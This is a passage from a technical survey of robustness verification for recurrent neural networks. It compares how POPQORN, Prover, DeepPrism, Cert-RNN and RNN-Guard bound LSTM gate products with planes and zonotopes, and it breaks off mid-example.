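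The other product, $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$, is less uniform. Where $v\le 0$, it is also a saddle. Where $v>0$, it is a saddle near $z=0$, but further out it can become a dome for positive $z$ and a bowl for negative $z$. At $v=1$, for example, it is a dome at $z=1$ and a bowl at $z=-1$. One rectangle can contain all three shapes. According to Ryou and colleagues, finding the best lower plane means solving a problem in six unknowns: the three coefficients, the two coordinates of a point in the rectangle and a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint. This problem has no closed-form solution.

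"Best" here means leaving the smallest volume between the plane and the surface. The surface is fixed, and a plane's average height over a rectangle equals its height at the centre. The best lower plane is therefore the sound plane that is highest at the centre, and the best upper plane is the sound plane that is lowest there.

### Searching by gradient descent

Ko and colleagues first show that sound planes exist. The product is continuous and the rectangle is closed and bounded, so the product has a minimum and a maximum on the rectangle, and horizontal planes at those two heights enclose the surface. These planes are the interval bounds, and they share the weakness of intervals because $A=B=0$ means no coefficient passes back to $v$ or $z$, so terms from earlier in the network cannot cancel.

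POPQORN therefore uses tilted planes. It finds their coefficients by gradient descent, with the inequalities above as constraints. An intermediate option is a line in one variable, such as $\alpha z+\beta$, that holds for every $v$ in its range. This bound varies with the state but not with the gate. Ko and colleagues derived bounds of all three kinds and compared them on LSTMs in a supplement.

Ryou and colleagues found this search too slow for their speech classifiers. They also object that it isn't guaranteed to converge to the best plane.

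A suboptimal plane gives a looser bound, but it is still sound if it does not cross the surface. A numerical optimiser checks this constraint at only finitely many points, so soundness requires a separate argument that it holds over the whole rectangle. Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues (2020), in *DIFFRNN*, supplied such an argument for the related problem of bounding how far the outputs of two similar recurrent networks can differ. They also computed their bounds by constrained optimisation, then passed them to dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints. If dReal finds that no point in the region can violate a bound, the bound is sound.

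An experiment in the same work shows how much gaps between bounds can loosen the final result. Mohammadinejad and colleagues took two identical networks, built a third that subtracts the output of one from the other, and used POPQORN to bound the difference. The difference is always zero, yet POPQORN could not prove an upper bound below 2. The two copies enter with opposite signs, so the backward pass uses upper relaxations for one copy where it uses lower relaxations for the other, and the gap between them remains.

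### Relaxing the factors first

The verifier can avoid the search by splitting the problem. It can bound the sigmoid and the tanh with lines, as in a feed-forward network, and then use closed-form bounds for the product of two numbers. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) derives these product bounds for attention, but they apply equally to gates.

Let $x\in[l_x,u_x]$ and $y\in[l_y,u_y]$. The differences $x-l_x$ and $y-l_y$ are never negative, so neither is their product:

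$$(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad xy \;\ge\; l_y\,x + l_x\,y - l_x l_y.$$

Using $u_y-y$ for the second difference gives an upper plane:

$$(x-l_x)(u_y-y)\ge 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad xy \;\le\; u_y\,x + l_x\,y - l_x u_y.$$

The remaining two combinations, which start from $u_x-x$, give another lower plane and another upper plane. All four are known as the McCormick inequalities, after Garth McCormick, who introduced them to global optimisation in 1976.

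By the same derivation, the first lower plane lies $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$ below the surface. It therefore touches the surface along the rectangle's edges $x=l_x$ and $y=l_y$ and is furthest from it at the corner opposite their intersection. The average gap is a quarter of the rectangle's area, so making both ranges ten times narrower makes the average gap a hundred times smaller.

No lower plane has a smaller average gap than the one given above. At the centre of the rectangle, this plane has height $\tfrac12(l_x u_y + u_x l_y)$, which is the average of $xy$ at the corners $(l_x,u_y)$ and $(u_x,l_y)$. The centre is the midpoint of these corners, so a plane that stays below the surface at both cannot be higher than this average at the centre. Shi and colleagues prove the same result with a longer argument that checks where the gap can reach its minimum. They also find that the two lower planes have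 the same average gap, and they use the first.

For an LSTM, take $a=\sigma(v)$ and $b=\tanh(z)$. Their ranges follow from the end points. The product step gives

$$\sigma(v)\tanh(z)\;\ge\; l_b\,a + l_a\,b - l_a l_b .$$

$l_a$ is always positive, so the lower line for tanh replaces $b$. The lower line for the sigmoid replaces $a$ if $l_b$ is positive, and the upper line replaces it if $l_b$ is negative. The result is a plane in $v$ and $z$, which the backward pass can use like any other. In the forget gate's product with the old cell state, the second factor is $z$ itself, so it needs no line.

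Each step is an inequality that holds over the whole range, so the plane is sound without further checks. The product step takes a few multiplications, and a short bisection finds the tangent points for the lines.

### A gate and a state that move together

The extreme case in which the gate and the state depend on the same number shows what the planes preserve. If $v=z=x$ with $x\in[-1,1]$, the product $\sigma(x)\tanh(x)$ has a minimum of about −0.207, near $x=-0.88$, and a maximum of 0.557 at $x=1$.

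Interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.557 to 0.557. The lower end is the product of the largest gate value, $\sigma(1)=0.731$, and the most negative state, $\tanh(-1)=-0.762$, although no single $x$ produces both.

For the closed-form planes, CROWN's rule gives the lines

$$0.236\,v+0.495\le\sigma(v)\le0.236\,v+0.505,\qquad 0.816\,z-0.055\le\tanh(z)\le0.816\,z+0.055.$$

With $a\in[0.269,0.731]$ and $b\in[-0.762,0.762]$, the product step gives $ab\ge-0.762\,a+0.269\,b+0.205$. The coefficient of $a$ is negative and calls for the upper line of the sigmoid, while $b$ takes the lower line of tanh:

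$$\sigma(v)\tanh(z)\;\ge\;-0.179\,v+0.220\,z-0.194.$$

Setting $v=z=x$ leaves $0.040\,x-0.194$, which is never below −0.234. If $v$ and $z$ could vary independently, the same plane would fall to −0.593, lower than the interval bound. The plane improves on the interval bound only because the two slopes cancel when the verifier substitutes $x$ for both variables.

For the maximum, however, the interval bound is tighter. The upper plane is $0.179\,v+0.220\,z+0.194$, which becomes $0.399\,x+0.194$ and reaches 0.593 at $x=1$, while the interval bound of 0.557 is exact. Both bounds are sound, so a verifier can compute both and keep the smaller one.

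This excess of 0.036 comes from CROWN's lines, which run above the sigmoid and tanh at the right end. The product step adds nothing to it, because at $x=1$ both factors are at the upper ends of their ranges, and the upper plane for $ab$ touches the surface at that corner. DeepPoly's upper lines meet both curves at the right end and would give 0.557 exactly, but its lines would also worsen the lower bound from −0.234 to −0.331.

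The choice between McCormick's two lower planes matters even more. Both give the same volume, but in this example the second one becomes $0.776\,x-0.219$ and falls to −0.996, because its slopes for $v$ and $z$ have the same sign and add up instead of cancelling.

With a smaller perturbation, the closed form does much better relative to intervals. For $x\in[-0.1,0.1]$, the true minimum is −0.0473. The interval bound is 0.0050 too low, and the closed-form bound is only 0.0001 too low.

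Single-variable lines don't help in the example on $[-1,1]$. The lower line in $z$ that is highest at the centre gives −0.563, and the corresponding line in $v$ gives −0.564. Both are slightly worse than the constant −0.557, because neither has the second slope needed for cancellation.

### Sampling points, then shifting the plane

The two-stage method never looks at the surface $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ as a whole. It bounds two curves and a product, and the errors accumulate. Prover, the verifier by Ryou and colleagues, fits a plane to the surface directly. It draws $n$ random points $(v_i,z_i)$ from the rectangle, 100 in their experiments, and solves

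$$\min_{A,B,C}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sigma(v_i)\tanh(z_i)-(Av_i+Bz_i+C)\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Av_i+Bz_i+C\le\sigma(v_i)\tanh(z_i)\ \text{ for all } i.$$

The $v_i$ and $z_i$ are now fixed numbers, so this is a linear program with three unknowns, which standard software solves exactly. The upper plane comes from a second linear program with the inequality reversed.

The plane respects the surface at the sampled points but may cross it between them. Prover therefore computes the worst violation over the whole rectangle,

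$$\Delta=\min_{(v,z)}\Big(\sigma(v)\tanh(z)-(Av+Bz+C)\Big),$$

and replaces $C$ by $C+\Delta$. The slopes stay as they were, and the plane moves down just far enough to be sound.

Finding $\Delta$ exactly relies on the fact that the minimum of a differentiable function over a rectangle lies at a corner, at a stationary point along an edge, or at a stationary point inside. We write $s=\sigma(v)$ and $t=\tanh(z)$.

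- On an edge where $v$ is fixed, the derivative in $z$ vanishes when $1-t^2=B/s$.
- On an edge where $z$ is fixed, the derivative in $v$ vanishes when $s(1-s)=A/t$.
- Inside the rectangle both derivatives must vanish, so $s(1-s)t=A$ and $s(1-t^2)=B$. Eliminating $t$ leaves a quartic in $s$:

$$s^4-(2+B)s^3+(1+2B)s^2-Bs-A^2=0.$$

With the four corners, this makes at most 16 points. Prover evaluates the gap at those that lie in the rectangle and takes the smallest value. For $\sigma(v)\,z$, the interior and the edges with fixed $v$ need no checking, because a saddle has no interior minimum and the gap is linear in $z$ along those edges. An earlier verifier for rotated and shifted images also sampled points and shifted the result, but it found the shift with a slow branch-and-bound search. Prover's shift is exact in real arithmetic, but an implementation finds the roots numerically and needs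 a small margin for rounding.

For example, on the square $[-1,1]\times[-1,1]$ with only the four corners as sample points, one optimal solution of the linear program is the plane $0.381\,z-0.176$. This plane satisfies every sampled constraint, but on the edge $v=1$ it rises above the surface by up to 0.0056, near $z=-0.85$. Shifting it down gives $0.381\,z-0.182$, which is sound on the whole square.

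Ryou and colleagues call their bounds asymptotically optimal. As the number of samples grows, the volume under the fitted plane approaches the best possible volume with high probability. The theorem concerns the volume, not the coefficients, and on this square the difference is important. By the midpoint argument used for McCormick's planes, no sound lower plane can be higher than −0.176 at the centre, and a whole family of sound planes reaches that height:

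$$A\,v+(A+0.381)\,z-0.176,\qquad -0.150\le A\le-0.074.$$

The lower planes of least volume all have the same volume, but they give different lower bounds when $v=z=x$, from −0.257 at one end of the family to −0.409 at the other. Which of them the linear program comes close to can depend on the random sample. The two-stage plane gives a tighter lower bound than any of them, −0.234, even though it leaves a larger volume because its height at the centre is only −0.194. For the maximum, the planes of least volume are tighter. Every upper plane of least volume gives the exact value, 0.557, while the two-stage plane with CROWN's lines gives 0.593.

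As with the lines for a single neuron, the planes that fit a product most closely may not give the tightest final bound. Prover can therefore also combine several planes per product, choosing the combination to help obtain the certificate.

The closed form needs no linear programs. Prover's are small, but the 14-step LSTM from POPQORN's digit experiment would need about 2,600 of them for each input and perturbation size.

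### Volume and surface area together

DeepPrism, presented at AAAI in 2026, keeps Prover's overall design but changes what the linear program minimises. In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues object that Prover chooses its upper and lower planes separately. The two planes and the four vertical walls of the rectangle enclose a box with a slanted top and bottom, and they try to make this box small.

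Its volume is the area of the rectangle times the distance between the planes at the centre:

$$V=(u_v-l_v)(u_z-l_z)\,H,\qquad H=\zeta^{U}-\zeta^{L},$$

where $\zeta^U$ and $\zeta^L$ are the heights of the two planes at the centre. Minimising $H$ therefore minimises the volume without averaging over random points. Prover's average approaches the same quantity as its sample grows.

The second ingredient is the surface area. The areas of the four walls add up to a multiple of $H$, so only the top and bottom contribute anything new. Their areas involve square roots, which a linear program cannot handle. Lin and colleagues replace them by the sum $D$ of the absolute height differences between each plane's four corners and its centre, and minimise

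$$\alpha H+(1-\alpha)D,\qquad \alpha=0.674.$$

They chose this $\alpha$ by trying values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.001 and keeping the one with the largest average certified margin. DeepPrism relies on Prover's shift for soundness.

The objective treats the two planes separately, although the motivation suggests a connection between them. $H$ is a difference of two heights, and $D$ is a sum with separate terms for each plane. Because the constraints also apply to each plane separately, one linear program for both planes has the same solutions as two programs solved one after the other. DeepPrism's contribution is a penalty on steep planes.

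That penalty strongly discourages tilting. Let $p$ and $q$ be the amounts by which a plane rises or falls from the centre of the rectangle to its edges, along $v$ and along $z$. The plane then contributes $4\max(|p|,|q|)$ to $D$. Tilting a lower plane can raise its centre by at most $|p|+|q|$, because the plane must still pass under the lowest corner of the surface. Tilting therefore improves the objective by at most $2\alpha\max(|p|,|q|)$ and worsens it by $4(1-\alpha)\max(|p|,|q|)$. For any $\alpha$ below 2/3, the penalty outweighs the improvement, and the program returns horizontal planes, which are the interval bounds. The chosen value of 0.674 is barely above this threshold.

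On the square $[-1,1]\times[-1,1]$ the penalty happens to help. The formula gives the lower plane $-0.154\,v+0.154\,z-0.249$, whose slopes cancel exactly when $v=z$:

| Planes | Lower plane at the centre | Lower bound for $v=z=x$ | Upper bound for $v=z=x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal (intervals) | −0.557 | −0.557 | 0.557 |
| Closed form, CROWN lines | −0.194 | −0.234 | 0.593 |
| Closed form, DeepPoly lines | −0.294 | −0.331 | 0.557 |
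| Least volume (Prover's target) | −0.176 | −0.257 to −0.409 | 0.557 |
| DeepPrism's formula | −0.249 | −0.249 | 0.557 |
| True range | | −0.207 | 0.557 |

The same penalty should produce a worse fit on a narrow rectangle. When both inputs range over $[-0.1,0.1]$, the surface is close to the plane $0.5\,z$, but the formula returns roughly $-0.025\,v+0.025\,z-0.047$, which is almost flat and loses most of the dependence on $z$. Lin and colleagues also describe the surface term as the distance from the highest point of the upper plane to the lowest point of the lower one. This second version penalises slopes much less and has no threshold. The two descriptions aren't equivalent, and the second is easier to reconcile with the results for quiet perturbations of speech, where DeepPrism does about as well as Prover.

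### How much the new objective gains

Lin and colleagues compared DeepPrism with Prover and with RNN-Guard, a 2023 verifier that tracks gate products with a variant of zonotopes. In the table below, Prover and DeepPrism used one upper and one lower plane per product. The networks are LSTMs that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, with a perturbation of 0.012. The last three columns give the percentage of inputs certified.

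| Frames | Units | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53 | 81 | 88 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

The improvement over Prover is 38 percentage points for the smallest network and 39 for the one with 7 frames, but only 7 for the two wider networks. Prover itself certifies slightly more inputs with two layers than with one, and its rate rises from 45% to 81% when the width doubles, so some of the difference may reflect the particular networks rather than the planes.

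On these digit networks, DeepPrism took 11% to 22% longer than Prover in all six configurations, although using a single linear program was also supposed to save time. DeepPrism was somewhat faster on the speech tasks.

DeepPrism's gains over Prover in certified inputs nearly disappear on speech. On Google Speech Commands, a set of spoken words with 35 labels, Prover certifies 44% at −100 decibels and DeepPrism 46%. Both certify 14% at −90 decibels and 3% at −80. On a set of spoken digits, both certify 97% and 90% at the two quietest perturbations, and DeepPrism leads by two or three points at the louder ones. The gains on film reviews fall in between, at 7 and 11 points for the two smallest perturbations and 1 to 5 points for the larger ones.

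This may be because quiet perturbations produce narrow rectangles, on which any reasonable pair of planes lies close to the surface. That would fit the spoken digits, where both verifiers certify nearly everything at −100 decibels. It fits Google Speech Commands less well, because most certificates fail there even at −100 decibels and few of those succeed with DeepPrism's planes.

The figures for RNN-Guard need more caution. Its certified percentages for spoken digits, from the quietest perturbation to the loudest, are 51, 39, 27, 11 and 0. The same five numbers appear in the same order for the film reviews, although the data, the network and the kind of perturbation are different. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence, so at least one of the two comparisons with RNN-Guard is probably unreliable.

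## Keeping correlations with zonotopes: Cert-RNN and RNN-Guard

POPQORN and Prover recover the dependence between neurons by substituting backwards. *Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) instead tracks it in a single forward pass. It encloses the perturbed sequence in a zonotope, whose shared noise terms record the dependence, and propagates the zonotope through the time steps.

### One forward pass

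Each perturbed coordinate of a frame gets its own noise term. For a max-norm ball of radius $\epsilon$,

$$\hat{x}^{(t)}_j = x^{(t)}_{0,j} + \epsilon\,\varepsilon_{t,j}, \qquad \varepsilon_{t,j}\in[-1,1].$$

The pre-activation $W\hat{x}^{(t)} + U\hat{h}^{(t-1)} + b$ is computed exactly. The new frame adds new noise terms, and the matrix $U$ recombines the coefficients of the old ones.

For tanh, Cert-RNN uses two parallel lines, as DeepZ does, but with a different slope. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *RNN-Guard*, restate Cert-RNN's choice. If the pre-activation lies in $[l,u]$, both lines take the slope of the chord:

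$$k=\frac{\tanh(u)-\tanh(l)}{u-l},\qquad k\,y+d\;\le\;\tanh(y)\;\le\;k\,y+c,$$

$$\hat{h}=k\,\hat{y}+\frac{c+d}{2}+\frac{c-d}{2}\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}.$$

A line of slope $k$ touches the curve where $1-\tanh^2(y)=k$, that is, where $\tanh(y)=\pm\sqrt{1-k}$. These points and the two ends of the range give the intercepts without a search. The sigmoid works the same way, with touching points where $\sigma(y)=\tfrac12\pm\sqrt{\tfrac14-k}$.

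On $[-1,1]$ the rule gives $0.762\,\hat{y}+0.082\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$. DeepZ's rule gave a new term of 0.34, about four times as large. But Cert-RNN's strip extends to ±0.843, beyond any value tanh takes on this range, while DeepZ's ends exactly at ±0.762. Neither rule is better for every purpose, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that richer shapes generally allow many rules that can't be ranked against one another.

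Zhang, Du and colleagues also say that the chord slope brings the two lines closest together. This is true where the curve bends in only one direction, but not on a range that straddles zero. On $[-1,1]$, CROWN's two lines happen to be parallel, with slope 0.816, and leave a noise term of only 0.055.

The two-step network used to illustrate POPQORN shows the effect on a final bound. Its output was $F=h^{(2)}-0.5\,h^{(1)}$, with both inputs in $[-0.5,0.5]$.

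| Method | Upper bound on $F$ |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.855 |
| Zonotope, DeepZ's slope | 0.572 |
| Zonotope, chord slope | 0.501 |
| Zonotope, CROWN's lines | 0.497 |
| Backward pass, CROWN's lines | 0.497 |
| True maximum | 0.494 |

The last two bounds agree for a general reason. Suppose the lines around every neuron are parallel and a neuron enters the final sum with coefficient $p$. The backward pass multiplies $p$ by the common slope and adds $|p|$ times half the gap between the lines. The zonotope stores half the gap as the coefficient of $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$ and adds the same amount at the end. For max-norm perturbations, a zonotope is therefore equivalent to backward linear bounds with parallel lines.

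### Multiplying a gate by a state

Take a forget gate and an old cell state that share one noise term and have one more each:

$$\hat{f}=0.45-0.10\,\varepsilon_1+0.05\,\varepsilon_2,\qquad \hat{c}=0.5+1.2\,\varepsilon_1+0.3\,\varepsilon_3.$$

Their ranges are $[0.3,0.6]$ and $[-1,2]$, and the four-corner rule puts the product in $[-0.6,1.2]$. Multiplying out gives a part that is linear in the noise terms,

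$$0.225+0.49\,\varepsilon_1+0.025\,\varepsilon_2+0.135\,\varepsilon_3,$$

and a quadratic remainder,

$$-0.12\,\varepsilon_1^2+0.06\,\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2-0.03\,\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_3+0.015\,\varepsilon_2\varepsilon_3.$$

A zonotope can represent the linear part exactly but has to enclose the remainder. The crudest method is to multiply the two radii, $0.15\times1.5=0.225$, and add the term $0.225\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$. The product then lies in $[-0.65,1.10]$.

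A square is never negative, which allows a better enclosure. The first term of the remainder lies in $[-0.12,0]$ and the other three add at most 0.105 in either direction, so the remainder lies in $[-0.225,0.105]$. Writing this as $-0.06+0.165\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$ gives

$$\widehat{fc}=0.165+0.49\,\varepsilon_1+0.025\,\varepsilon_2+0.135\,\varepsilon_3+0.165\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}},$$

with range $[-0.65,0.98]$. The true range is $[-0.6,0.8]$. The zonotope improves on the interval at the top and is slightly worse at the bottom.

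The linear part matters more later in the network. If a later layer subtracts $0.4c$ from this product, the coefficients of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_3$ mostly cancel and the zonotope gives $[-0.25,0.18]$. Intervals give $[-1.4,1.6]$, and the true range is about $[-0.20,0.08]$.

Applied to $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$, this procedure creates three noise terms: one for the sigmoid, one for the tanh and one for the product. Cert-RNN gets by with one. It encloses the whole surface between two parallel planes,

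$$a_1v+a_2z+C_1\;\le\;\sigma(v)\tanh(z)\;\le\;a_1v+a_2z+C_2,$$

and sets the result to $a_1\hat{v}+a_2\hat{z}+\tfrac12(C_1+C_2)+\tfrac12(C_2-C_1)\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$. The forget gate's product $\sigma(v)\,z$ gets planes of the same form. Du and colleagues divided the possible input ranges into cases and worked out formulas for the planes in each, which replaces POPQORN's gradient descent.

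Parallel planes have a cost on wide ranges. On the square $[-1,1]\times[-1,1]$, the closest pair is approximately $0.384\,z\pm0.179$. The slope in $v$ is zero because the best lower planes fall as $v$ grows and the best upper planes rise, and a parallel pair can't do both. If $v$ and $z$ are the same number $x$, as in the example used earlier to compare planes, the bounds become:

| Enclosure of $\sigma(x)\tanh(x)$ on $[-1,1]$ | Lower | Upper |
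|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.557 | 0.557 |
| Closest parallel planes | −0.563 | 0.563 |
| Three noise terms, squares kept non-negative | −0.447 | 0.622 |
| Separate planes (closed form, CROWN lines) | −0.234 | 0.593 |
| True range | −0.207 | 0.557 |

For this gate, the parallel planes are worse than intervals. They still capture how the product depends on $z$, which can help in later layers, but not how it depends on $v$.

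### Cert-RNN against POPQORN

Du and colleagues compared the two verifiers on 8 vanilla RNNs and 9 LSTMs with different numbers of layers and hidden units, all trained on handwritten digits. They also tested one RNN and one LSTM, each with 32 units, on each of three text tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews, detecting toxic comments and detecting malicious web addresses. For each input, they searched for the largest max-norm radius that each verifier could certify.

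*Cert-RNN* reports larger average radii than POPQORN for every network, and the differences were statistically significant in a rank test. For the vanilla RNN mentioned earlier, the average radius was 1.86 times as large. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) reports a speedup of at least 19 times.

Du and colleagues attribute POPQORN's smaller radii to relaxations that don't retain the correlations between variables. This explanation is doubtful for a vanilla RNN, because POPQORN's backward pass retains the same correlations and can reproduce any zonotope bound if it uses the same bounding lines. The choice of lines may explain the smaller radii, and so may the final test, since zonotope verifiers usually bound the difference between two scores directly and POPQORN doesn't.

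Du and colleagues found larger certified radii for LSTMs with fewer layers or fewer units, and concluded that smaller networks are more robust. But a smaller certified radius can mean either that a network is less robust or that its bounds are looser, and every extra layer adds relaxations. Results for width also differ across studies. POPQORN's radii rose slightly as its LSTMs grew wider, and Lin and colleagues certified more inputs for wider LSTMs with all three verifiers they tested.

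Besides certifying finished networks, Du and colleagues proposed using the radii to compare defences, find the words that most affect a prediction and train more robust networks. Their training method combined the ordinary loss with a worst-case loss computed from Cert-RNN's bounds. On three datasets, the resulting networks had larger certified radii than networks trained with IBP. They attributed this to Cert-RNN bounding tanh more accurately than IBP. For a single tanh, however, IBP is more accurate, because it gives the exact range while Cert-RNN's chord strip overshoots it, so any advantage must come from correlations carried across several layers.

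### From one frame to all frames

Du and colleagues perturbed a single frame in most of their tests. They also ran a test with all frames perturbed, and the certified radii fell. RNN-Guard, by an overlapping group, focuses on perturbing all frames. Zhang, Du and colleagues call it the first certified defence against attacks on several frames, but this overlooks the earlier all-frame test and POPQORN's digit experiments, in which every frame could also be perturbed.

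A certificate that covers changes to all frames also covers changes to any single frame, but the reverse is not true. With 20 frames and 10 permitted versions of each, an attacker who can change only one frame has about 200 sequences to choose from, while one who can change every frame has $10^{20}$.

The bounds also get looser, because perturbing more frames widens the pre-activation ranges, and two lines enclose a longer piece of the curve less tightly. For tanh, doubling the range from $[-0.5,0.5]$ to $[-1,1]$ raises the new noise term under the chord rule from 0.014 to 0.082, nearly sixfold. The wider zonotope then widens the ranges at the next time step.

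### Adding a box to the zonotope

InterZono, the domain that Zhang, Du and colleagues introduced, is the intersection of two zonotopes. The main one follows Cert-RNN's rules. The other, the support domain, starts again as an axis-aligned box after every nonlinearity. For tanh the box runs from $\tanh(l)$ to $\tanh(u)$. For a gate product $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$, whose first factor is always positive, its ends are

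$$\min\{\sigma(l_v)\tanh(l_z),\,\sigma(u_v)\tanh(l_z)\}\quad\text{and}\quad\max\{\sigma(l_v)\tanh(u_z),\,\sigma(u_v)\tanh(u_z)\}.$$

Both zonotopes pass through the next affine layer. The verifier then computes lower and upper bounds from each and keeps the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound. In the hand-worked product, the zonotope gave $[-0.65,0.98]$ and the interval $[-0.6,1.2]$, so InterZono would use $[-0.6,0.98]$. These tighter ranges determine the lines and planes for the next nonlinearity, which is how the box improves the main zonotope.

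For the two-step network, the box narrows the range of the second pre-activation from ±0.738 to ±0.731, and the bound on $F$ falls only from 0.5006 to 0.5002. The correction can apply many more times in an LSTM, since each step has three gate products per unit.

Zhang, Du and colleagues prove that the intersection after one nonlinearity is at least as tight as the main zonotope alone. This doesn't guarantee a tighter bound at the end of a network, where a change of slope can disturb cancellations, but InterZono did better in all eight of their comparisons. These used networks that classify film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or business reviews from Yelp, and allowed every word embedding to change.

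| Data | Network | Certified with zonotope (%) | Certified with InterZono (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | LSTM, 32 units | 6.80 | 14.81 |
| Film reviews | LSTM, 64 units | 5.79 | 10.58 |
| Film reviews | GRU, 32 units | 17.38 | 17.83 |
| Film reviews | GRU, 64 units | 17.14 | 18.18 |
| Yelp | LSTM, 32 units | 15.67 | 27.37 |
| Yelp | LSTM, 64 units | 14.32 | 22.60 |
| Yelp | GRU, 32 units | 21.69 | 22.07 |
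| Yelp | GRU, 64 units | 28.81 | 29.44 |

The gains are large for LSTMs and around one percentage point or less for GRUs. Zhang, Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the LSTM having more nonlinear operations. The extra box added almost no time on the film reviews, where both versions certified the test set of about 4,800 reviews in roughly 74 seconds. On Yelp it increased the running time by 12% to 21%.

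The Yelp networks have exactly the same ordinary accuracies as the ones Zhang, Du and colleagues trained with RNN-Guard, so they are probably the same networks. Training had already adapted them to InterZono's bounds, so the advantage could be smaller on networks trained another way.

### Training on the worst output

To train a network, RNN-Guard takes the largest cross-entropy loss that any point of the output domain could produce and adds it, with a weight, to the ordinary loss. The tasks here all have two classes, so cross-entropy depends only on the margin between the correct score and the wrong one. If $m$ is the certified lower bound on that margin, the worst-case loss is

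$$\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right).$$

Since $m$ comes from sums, products and slopes of the network's weights, gradient descent can raise it directly.

The next table gives results for an LSTM with 32 units on film reviews, where every coordinate of every embedding may change by up to 0.03. PGD is a standard attack that repeatedly follows the gradient and steps back inside the permitted set. The adaptive attack searches over many combinations of attack methods and loss functions. FGSM and PGD training add attacked examples to the training data, while the last three methods train on certified bounds.

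| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Accuracy under adaptive attack (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.24 | 0.41 | 44.70 | 30.32 | 9 |
| FGSM | 75.89 | 1.00 | 62.23 | 54.26 | 23 |
| PGD | 75.95 | 0.65 | 62.14 | 46.89 | 153 |
| POPQORN+ | 74.77 | 0.97 | 38.91 | 30.11 | 461 |
| Cert-RNN | 74.61 | 0.69 | 36.19 | 23.21 | 14,393 |
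| RNN-Guard | 73.94 | 65.29 | 67.61 | 56.80 | 3,487 |

RNN-Guard raises certified accuracy from almost zero to 65% and lowers ordinary accuracy by little more than one point. The drop in ordinary accuracy is larger, about seven points, for the same kind of LSTM on Yelp and for a vanilla RNN on film reviews.

Two figures in the bottom row are inconsistent as they stand. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under an attack that stays within the certified limits, yet 65.29% of the reviews have certificates and only 56.80% are still classified correctly under the adaptive attack. The same problem occurs in all eight configurations that Zhang, Du and colleagues attacked this way. The gap is largest for a vanilla RNN on toxic comments, at 76.41% certified and 36.56% correct under attack. Either the attack made larger changes than the certificates allow for, the two tests differed in some other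 way, or some certificates are wrong. The PGD results are consistent with the certificates, so a fault in the adaptive test seems more likely, but they don't rule out the other explanations.

The comparison with the two other certified methods is also less informative than it looks, because Zhang, Du and colleagues trained those networks against changes to one frame and tested them against changes to all frames. POPQORN+, their adaptation of POPQORN for training, takes 461 seconds for about 39,000 reviews, or some 12 milliseconds per review. The original took minutes per input, so POPQORN+ must do a much smaller computation. Its speed relative to Cert-RNN therefore doesn't contradict the earlier finding that Cert-RNN is faster than the original POPQORN.

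The table also shows that comparing defences by their certified accuracy, as proposed, would not reflect the improvement from PGD training. The PGD-trained network has almost no certificates, yet it keeps 46.89% accuracy under the adaptive attack, far more than the ordinary network.

### Noise terms, memory and time

Cert-RNN ran out of time or GPU memory on every LSTM with 64 units and on all the Yelp networks. In an LSTM with 32 units and 50-dimensional embeddings, each word adds 50 noise terms for its embedding and 96 for the three gate products per unit. After 20 words the zonotope has 2,920 noise terms, and each of the 64 coordinates of the hidden and cell states needs a coefficient for every term. Training also has to keep the coefficients from earlier steps to compute gradients, so its memory use grows with the square of the sequence length. A verifier can merge small noise terms into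 one per coordinate, which is sound but discards the correlations they recorded.

A backward pass stores much less. It keeps the slopes and intercepts of the lines or planes for each neuron, plus one set of coefficients for the step it has reached. But it has to go back over the earlier steps to compute each new range.

The running times of the two approaches grow at the same rate, although the zonotope method needs only one forward pass. For $T$ steps and $n$ units, with embeddings of similar size, the backward method makes about $T^2/2$ substitutions of $n^3$ operations each. The zonotope method processes each step once, but by step $t$ every unit has a number of noise coefficients proportional to $tn$, and multiplying the weight matrices by them takes on the order of $tn^3$ operations. Over all steps, the total is also on the order of $T^2n^3$. Much of Cert-RNN's speed advantage on LSTMs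 therefore probably comes from using formulas to compute its planes.

Backward bounds also handle other norms better. POPQORN's last step is exact for a Euclidean ball, whereas Cert-RNN has to enclose the ball in a max-norm box. With 50 coordinates, this can make the computed effect of a frame up to $\sqrt{50}\approx7$ times too large.

Zonotope analysis also can't fit its lines to each target neuron the way *Fastened CROWN* does for backward bounds. It fixes one slope per neuron before moving to the next layer and uses that slope for every later quantity.

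## Refining a certificate that fails: several planes and branching

The planes that leave the least volume around each gate product do not always give the best bound on the class margin, because the bound depends on how the slopes of all the planes combine. Ryou and colleagues illustrate this with an LSTM cell small enough to check by hand.

The cell has two units, one input $x\in[-1.2,1.2]$ and an initial state of zero. All the gates in a unit receive the same pre-activation, $x$ in unit 1 and $0.5x+1$ in unit 2. The second class is correct, so the margin is $h_2-h_1$. Its true minimum is about 0.10, at $x=1.2$, so no input in this range changes the predicted class. But when the verifier bounds every product with the planes that enclose the least volume, it can prove only that the margin is at least −0.11, so the certificate fails.

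Let $o$ be the output gate's pre-activation in unit 2 and $c$ the cell state there. Prover finds two different lower planes for $h_2=\sigma(o)\tanh(c)$:

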